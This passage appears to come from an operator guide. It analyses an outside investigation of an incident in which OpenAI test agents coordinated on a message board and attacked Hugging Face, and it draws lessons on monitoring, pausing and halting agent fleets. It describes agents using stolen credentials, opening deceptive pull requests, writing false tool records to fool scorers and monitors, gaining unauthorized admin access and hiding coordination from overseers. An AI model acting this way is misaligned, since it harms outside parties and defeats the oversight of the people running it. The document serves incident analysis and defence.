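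That is good enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they were a minute apart.

### What a sample of 100 messages can show

To check whether their 1,300 transcripts were missing important agents, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and had a model search every transcript for where each one came from.

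| Result of the search | Messages |
| :- | :- |
| Found the agent and the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the tool call | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The sample is informative because it came from the board, whereas a sample of actions from the transcripts would have left out agents whose transcripts were missing.

Suppose the model had found an agent for all 100 messages. If a share *p* of all messages came from missing agents, the chance of seeing no misses would be

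(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

When *p* is 3%, this is about 5%. So even with no misses, up to about 3% of the messages, or some 1,900 of the 63,000, could still have come from missing agents, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the investigators would have needed about 300 messages without a miss.

With the one miss they found, the limit is about 4.7%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their data wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample makes that likely, but alone it barely rules out a figure below 95%. The result for tool calls is weaker. Seven of the 100 messages had no identified tool call, and the true share of such messages could be as high as about 13%.

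The sample was also drawn by message rather than by agent. An agent that posted 20 messages had only about a 3% chance of appearing in it, but could do as much damage as one that posted far more. If the model matched a message to the wrong agent, the coverage looks better than it is.

### Gaps in the record

| Gap | Extent | What it leaves uncertain |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No times for single actions | Most estimates are off by seconds or minutes, a few by hours | The order of events that were close together |
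| Missing stretches | Resets of the agents' machines erased about 3–4% of activity, and some transcripts end early | What an agent did just before a reset or after the cut |
| Other channels | OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages on the shared service, and agents also used outside services | What agents arranged elsewhere |
| False tool records | At least 96 transcripts, about 7% | Whether a recorded command was the one that ran |
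| AI analysts | Well over a thousand pages of analysis | Which errors the investigators didn't catch |

A reset also returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent found messages it had written but had no memory of sending. An agent can therefore give an investigator an honest but incorrect account of what it did.

The AI analysts' unreliability is the most worrying weakness because all the other findings relied on their work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

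The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst who reviewed the case suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved the pull request.

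Most of the analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Repeating part of the work with another developer's model would have been a useful check. An open model running on OpenAI's computers could have done this without sending the transcripts to a competitor.

### Two accounts of the altered records

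The false tool records that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests. In one, the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL". They expect that somewhat more than 96 transcripts were altered, because their search missed some cases that they found by other means.

However, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true, depending on what OpenAI means.

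OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a separate record that the agents never reached. In that case, the false entries would appear only in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they received, which is a reason to doubt this explanation, but they couldn't check.

OpenAI may also mean only that no agent managed to change an entry after the system had stored it. That fits the investigators' findings, since they saw many agents try to rewrite their earlier history and none succeed. On this reading, OpenAI's statement is true but much less reassuring than it sounds, because an unedited log can still contain false entries, as a hash chain can. A monitor reading that log would have seen those entries too.

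Neither report settles the question. OpenAI could settle it by showing what its monitors logged for the tool calls in those 96 transcripts. The false records weren't well hidden. The agents' preparations appeared in their transcripts, and they wrote openly in their reasoning about wanting to fool the scorer.

### An orchestrator that no operator had built

PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, according to Wijk and colleagues. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face.

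Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this one agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but even 15% would mean that this agent's plans reached a large part of the group.

The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when none came. Symphony's scheduler enforces its claims on tickets, but these rules worked only when agents chose to follow them.

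Identity was a problem here too. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action that the other agent hadn't wanted. Some agents then started signing their messages, and by the end of the day 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures didn't connect a key to a session that OpenAI had registered, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

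An agent, rather than a person, started the delegation chain for all this work. Each agent's transcript might show a clear assignment from another agent, as a subagent's would in an ordinary fleet. An overseer who checks only that the work was assigned would find nothing wrong.

The agents asked each other for permission. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found only three to six cases. None of those agents alerted a human.

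### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report includes a dated list of events, which shows that the company had several chances to stop the activity before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| :- | :- |
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first known request to other agents, for a missing file |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
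| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| July 4–6 | The shared service fails under the agents' traffic. Responders find unauthorized administrator access and rebuild the service |
| July 7 | Security tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
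| July 19 | Another alert leads responders to ExploitGym, and they begin stopping the runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights the responders' decision on June 27 to let the run continue, even though they knew that agents were communicating through an improvised board. This is the most instructive of the missed warnings because the monitoring worked, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. A week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still weren't aware of the board or its significance.

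OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

OpenAI made the connection through details that appeared in both companies' records. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

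### OpenAI's new rules for alerts, pauses and halts

OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The page starts the 30-minute limit described earlier for ruling out a real problem or pausing the work. OpenAI is also working on software that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

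Under the pause rule, staff should have made a different decision on June 27, because the alert was real and nobody could have dismissed it as a false positive. They might still have considered the activity real but harmless, which seems to be roughly what happened. To prevent that, OpenAI plans to list behaviors that always require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and to specify who can order a pause and who can approve a restart.

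OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find. People also need time to act on an alert. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. At that pace, they would have posted about 400 more if an hour had passed between detection and pause.

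OpenAI is also building a tool to halt work across the whole company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. The July response shows why it needs one, and why halting a whole class of agents requires a complete list of what belongs to it. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped another version from the same family.

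### Objections to the inquiry

OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. It chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. Almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigation didn't cover the message boards during training in the spring or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It also didn't assess whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded.

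Forlini notes the narrow date range and lists what OpenAI left out of its own report, such as the prompt its researchers gave the agents. The investigators couldn't test whether the research model would behave differently with solvable tasks or a smaller budget, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

Critics also question whether the inquiry was independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls. Some critics want a public body with legal powers, like the ones that investigate plane crashes.

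The strongest of these objections concern what the inquiry left out. Its main counts are more reliable, because the investigators tested how complete their data was, and OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more. But nobody outside OpenAI has done the same for the events of May, June or July 19.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had failed to stop the attack, deceived the public and withheld details of such incidents from the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

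### What carries over to ordinary coding fleets

The incident's numbers don't apply to ordinary coding projects. A team that finds 50 agents working on its import program, for example, has no reason to expect 7% of their transcripts to contain false records. OpenAI's agents had instructions to break into software, some had budgets that lasted for days, and most ran a model that the company never intended to release.

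The usual safeguards also seem to make a large difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that Codex's normal harness and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, on a problem it already understood, and even a low rate can produce incidents in a very large fleet.

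Symphony's agents can also be given impossible tasks. The agent that left the first note in May needed a file it couldn't reach for a task that wasn't a security test, and the same could happen on any ticket. Suppose ABC-150 asks for a test with a customer's sample file, but nobody has uploaded it. Symphony doesn't limit the number of sessions, so agents could keep looking for the file for days. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the board. A cap on sessions therefore limits risk as well as cost, and a status such as "Needs Answer" gives a stuck agent a better option than looking for a workaround.

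The lesson about shared services also applies to coding agents. Fifty of them may share a package store, a test database and a task board, and they can leave each other messages anywhere that two of them can write. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the shared service, which creates the same problem as Symphony's shared Linear key. An operator should list these places, give each session its own credential for them where possible, and check now and then what agents have written there, because a monitor that reads one transcript at a time may miss a plan spread across many.

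Ordinary operators can also make a reconstruction much easier than OpenAI's was. Storing the exact time of every tool call takes almost no space and would have made the investigators' estimates unnecessary. To check how complete its session records are, an operator can take 300 random changes from a shared service's own history and look for the session that made each one.

The tool for halting agents needs a test as well. On a quiet day, the operator could halt every agent of one type and then check the model vendor's usage records for any still running.
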